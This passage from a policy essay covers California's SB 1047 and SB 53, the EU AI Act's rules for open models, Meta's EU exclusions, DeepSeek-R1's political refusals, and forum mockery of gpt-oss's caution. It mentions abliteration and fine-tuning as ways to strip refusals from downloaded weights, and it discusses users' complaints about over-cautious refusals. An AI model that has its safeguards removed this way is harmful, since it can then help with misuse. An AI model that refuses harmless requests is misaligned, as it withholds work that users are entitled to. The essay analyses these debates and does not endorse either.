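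Supporters of the bill did not necessarily see this as a flaw. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped Meta, Meta should have been stopped. His argument makes sense if a model really could help to kill thousands of people, but it is much less persuasive if the most likely outcome is that lawyers block a harmless model because they can't prove it harmless. The objection that liability would discourage large open releases was well founded, but whether that counted against the bill depended on how dangerous those releases would be.

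### Was it regulatory capture?

Critics on the forum also suspected that "safety" was a pretext for regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to burden smaller competitors. One member thought "AI safety" laws would leave only big corporations with access to good training data and bring new censorship and surveillance. The member may not have been writing about SB 1047, which did not restrict access to training data.

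The large firms' behaviour doesn't fit the suspicion well. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Anthropic offered its support only if the legislature weakened the bill. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation*, published by Hendrycks's organisation, Anthropic wanted penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, and wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and the rules for computing clusters. The legislature largely accepted the change to penalties and replaced the agency with a smaller board, but kept the cluster rules. The board's nine members were to include someone from the open-source community, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

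Small competitors were also exempt, since few of them could spend $100 million on training a model. But the bill could still favour some companies, whether or not they had asked for it. Howard pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own machines, so rules about releasing weights have little effect on them. Meta was also a giant, but it gave its weights away. The members had good reason to expect the bill to favour closed models, but much less reason to think that this was its purpose.

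### The veto and SB 53

Organisations that build or distribute open models shared some of the forum's concerns. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, submitted comments on the bill with Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI. After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the serious harm it might do to open source.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, he objected that the bill focused on large models when small ones could pose similar risks, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The objection about use resembles Howard's argument for regulating deployment. The objection about size should have worried hobbyists, because a law written to satisfy it could cover the small models that SB 1047 did not.

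The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, a prominent opponent of the bill, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, writing that open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realised. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz responded to the governor's veto message by writing that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Ng's description omits how few models the bill covered, but the bill did require more than the policy Mowshowitz described, since it banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. Lee and colleagues quote no member of r/LocalLLaMA on the veto.

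In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker successor to SB 1047. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the bill mainly required developers to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It left out liability for catastrophic harm, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the most controversial part of SB 1047.

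## European rules, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2024 to 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union had already adopted a law that covered far more models. The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The duties fall on a model's "provider", whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* warned developers outside Europe that the Act applies to them too if they offer their models there.

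### What the Act requires of open models

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that many operations, so the definition includes many models small enough to run at home. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's main threshold, carries "systemic risk", and it gives the model's provider further duties.

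| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
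| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the partial exemption, a provider must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a licence requiring payment for commercial use would disqualify a model, and collecting personal data in return for access usually would too.

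The forum's purists would dislike that this definition requires only a summary of the training data, while its pragmatists would find the definition too strict about licences. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, requires platforms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama may not qualify even though hobbyists can use it freely. Willison has discussed a theory that Meta insists on calling Llama "open source" because of the Act's special rules.

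A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. But it can't escape the extra duties by pointing to its safeguards, according to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced. This makes particular sense for open weights, because other people can remove the safeguards. Under the guidelines, a provider should also keep assessing and reducing risks while the model is in use. A company that has published its weights can keep studying the risks but can't fix the copies on other people's computers. The Act doesn't forbid releasing the weights, but the duty to keep reducing risks is harder to carry out for an open model than for a closed one.

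### When a fine-tune makes someone a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model's training compute is secret, as it often is, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

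The lower of those thresholds is about 3.3×10^22 operations. The hobby fine-tune calculated for SB 1047, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million more tokens, takes 4.8×10^18, or about one seven-thousandth as many. A high-end gaming card performing 10^14 operations a second could finish it in 13 hours, but would need more than ten years to reach the threshold. Anyone who reached it would have to document only the changes and the new training data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

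The guidelines are not legally binding, and the one-third rule is only an indication of what counts as a significant change. Abliteration can make a model stop refusing with almost no computing power, so it would never count as significant if regulators looked only at computation. It might count if they looked at the change in risk, at least for a very capable model. For now, the Commission's rule does not affect hobbyists, and it also does little about the easy removal of safeguards that worries critics of open weights.

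Volunteers who train a model from scratch have more reason to worry, because they could pass 10^23 operations by pooling data-centre processors. They would then need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, even if they gave the model away.

### Meta's European exclusions

European hobbyists lost access to some models because of Meta's own decision. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU, whose regulation it called unpredictable. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta had planned to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had received an order to pause training on EU data. It still intended to release the model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical data protection law,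 because it thought regulators there were clearer.

Meta also promised Europeans a larger, text-only Llama 3, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *The EU AI Act migth prevent Meta from implementing their AI models* (Calviño, 2024) pointed out that the computation used to train it could put it in the systemic-risk class. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have been the obvious model to withhold if the AI Act had been Meta's main worry in 2024.

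By 2025 Meta was giving a different reason. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta cited uncertainty about the AI Act for shutting developers in the EU out of the Llama 4 licence. Europeans could still use products that other companies built with the model.

There is little evidence of what r/LocalLLaMA thought about European regulation. Only two threads on it are documented, both about Meta's exclusions, and Lee and colleagues' passage on regulation mentions SB 1047 but not the EU law. The first thread, from July 2024, was titled "Thanks to regulators, upcoming Multimodal Llama models won't be available to EU businesses". It had 341 points and 138 comments when AINews, a newsletter that tracks AI discussion on several sites, listed it in *mini nemo turbo lite smol models go brrr gpt4o version* (2024). The title blames regulators for a decision that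 Meta made, though their questions about its training data did lead to that decision.

The second thread, *Can Llama3.2 Vision be used by researchers in europe?*, survives in a saved copy. Its members were more interested in working out what they could do than in condemning the Act. One recalled that research was exempt from most of it. This was roughly right. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, describes full or partial exemptions for models developed for research. Another member replied that the Act was irrelevant because Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 gave people living in the EU no rights to the multimodal models. A third called using them there "just software piracy" and was sure that Meta would never pursue individuals, because doing so would bring it only bad publicity.

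Members also discussed whether someone in Europe could get around the licence by using the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. One thought such a person might count as an "end user", whom the licence allowed, but noted that this wouldn't help anyone who wanted to fine-tune the model. Another doubted that a company like OpenRouter could be built in the EU, and predicted "a lot of grief" once the rules for language models took effect in August 2025. Not everyone in the thread resented European law, and one member responded to the exclusion by again using the GDPR to make American companies delete their data.

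### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The Commission also oversaw a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The drafting supported one of the forum's suspicions, that rules written with large companies in mind can catch open projects by accident. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, recalls in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that the first draft contained requirements no open-source AI project could have met. The organisation took part in the drafting and secured changes. For example, the third draft, in March 2025, made acceptable-use policies optional. Such policies restrict what people may do with a model, which conflicts with the principle that an open-source licence is supposed to allow use for any purpose.

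Meta refused to sign the finished code but was still bound by the Act. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way and persuade the Commission that its method is adequate.

For the first year, the Commission offered to work with companies that had signed the code rather than penalise them for incomplete compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce all the duties for general-purpose models with fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

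The grief that the forum member predicted had not appeared in model releases by mid-2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that delays and exclusions had become less common over time, and that no company withheld or delayed a publicly released model there between January and May 2026. GovAI suggests that clearer data protection guidance may be part of the reason. But the count stops before the Commission could impose fines, and it can't show whether small developers decided not to publish.

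### DeepSeek-R1's political refusals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. It declined to answer some questions that are politically sensitive in China, such as those about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The refusals came partly from the weights, so running the model at home would bypass any filter on DeepSeek's website but would not remove all the refusals.

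The word "censorship" fit better here than it had for Llama 2's refusal to help someone kill time, and researchers use it too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured how models from several parts of the world answered questions about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. It separates hard censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from soft censorship, in which it answers but omits or plays down something important. Both varied with the model, the language of the question and the region where the political figure was born. The study therefore does not support the idea that only Chinese models avoid political subjects, though its comparison across models is not a specific test of R1's downloadable weights.

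The distinction also affects how the censorship can be undone. Abliteration may get a model to talk about a forbidden subject, but it doesn't correct a one-sided account or supply facts the model has learned to omit. Further training can do more, as it did in Howard's example of Dolphin, the uncensored version of Qwen 2.

It is not known how members of r/LocalLLaMA compared R1's refusals with those of American models. Lee and colleagues, who stopped collecting data days after the release, quote nobody on the subject. Members had argued since 2023 that users should set their own standards, a principle that would count against both kinds of refusal. But a member could, without contradiction, object more to a refusal to discuss a massacre, which mainly protects a government, than to a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, which withholds information that could hurt other people.

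### gpt-oss and the jokes about safety

On 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties began, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification. Members of the forum had long asked for this kind of release, but many of them made fun of it.

AINews (2025) recorded the busiest threads, including those about the new models, on the day of the release and again a day later. It lists r/LocalLLaMA together with a similar forum, r/LocalLLM.

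| Thread | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI, I don't feel SAFE ENOUGH" | 1,444 | 140 |
| "OpenAI released their open-weight models!!!" | 1,124 | 375 |
| "What, you don't like your new SOTA model?" | 737 | 123 |
| "Safemaxxed for your safety!" | 369 | 24 |
| "gpt-oss-120b is safetymaxxed" | 349 | 122 |
| "How did you enjoy the experience so far?" | 341 | 24 |
| "I FEEL SO SAFE! THANK YOU SO MUCH OPENAI!" | 241 | 39 |

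"SOTA" stands for "state of the art", and "safetymaxxed" is a mocking term for a model whose makers put safety above everything else. The most popular joke scored higher than the announcement, so the forum still disliked safety training after the improvements that came with Llama 3.

The scores are only a rough guide to how widely members shared it. A Reddit score is approximately the votes for a post minus the votes against, so it hides how many people disagreed, and someone pleased with the release could still upvote a joke about it. Jokes are also quick to read and upvote. The top joke drew about one comment for every ten points, while the announcement drew about one for every three. Members were still enthusiastic about new models in general. On release day, a speech model smaller than 25 megabytes scored 1,752 points, more than any of the gpt-oss threads.

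The gpt-oss models also drew praise. AINews's summary of "How did you enjoy the experience so far?" describes a long comment that called the smaller model's scientific knowledge excellent for its size and gpt-oss's analysis of code impressive, but complained about its caution. A language model helped write AINews's summaries, so the wording may not be the member's own. Outside the forum, Mowshowitz came to a similar view in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He thought the models were clearly good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for but weak on general knowledge, and he noted many complaints about obtrusive safety mechanisms. He also warned that some users had set the models up wrongly, which could have made them look worse than they were.

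### Why OpenAI added the safeguards

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases its argument on the fact that an open release cannot be undone, a point critics of Llama 2 had raised two years earlier. One of those critics had also complained that Meta's testers attacked the model only with prompts.

OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b itself, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety policy. OpenAI also examined whether the release would give people biological capabilities that existing open models lacked, and found that those models already came close on most tests. This is the marginal-risk comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had recommended. Its weakness is that every developer can use the last release to justify the next, so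 many small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

The results are a better argument against gpt-oss's refusals than most of the jokes about them. If the model is not catastrophically dangerous even after hostile retraining, its refusals can't be what prevents a catastrophe. They may still reduce ordinary misuse by people who won't bother to modify a model, and they protect OpenAI's reputation, but those benefits have to be weighed against the irritation of users with harmless requests. Thread titles and the high scores of jokes don't show how often gpt-oss refused such requests. That would take a measured refusal rate, like the ones Röttger and colleagues reported for Llama 2.

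OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material, especially about biology, out of the training data. Members could suppress the refusals through abliteration, as they had with earlier models, but that would not give the model knowledge it had never learned. Someone would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and effort than abliteration.

The European rules probably add little to OpenAI's burden for this model. Gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, OpenAI would have had to train it on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, about twenty times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason, but the margin is wide. Since gpt-oss-120b also has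 public weights and an Apache licence, it looks like a candidate for the Act's partial exemption. However, OpenAI attached a usage policy, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was compatible with a free licence.
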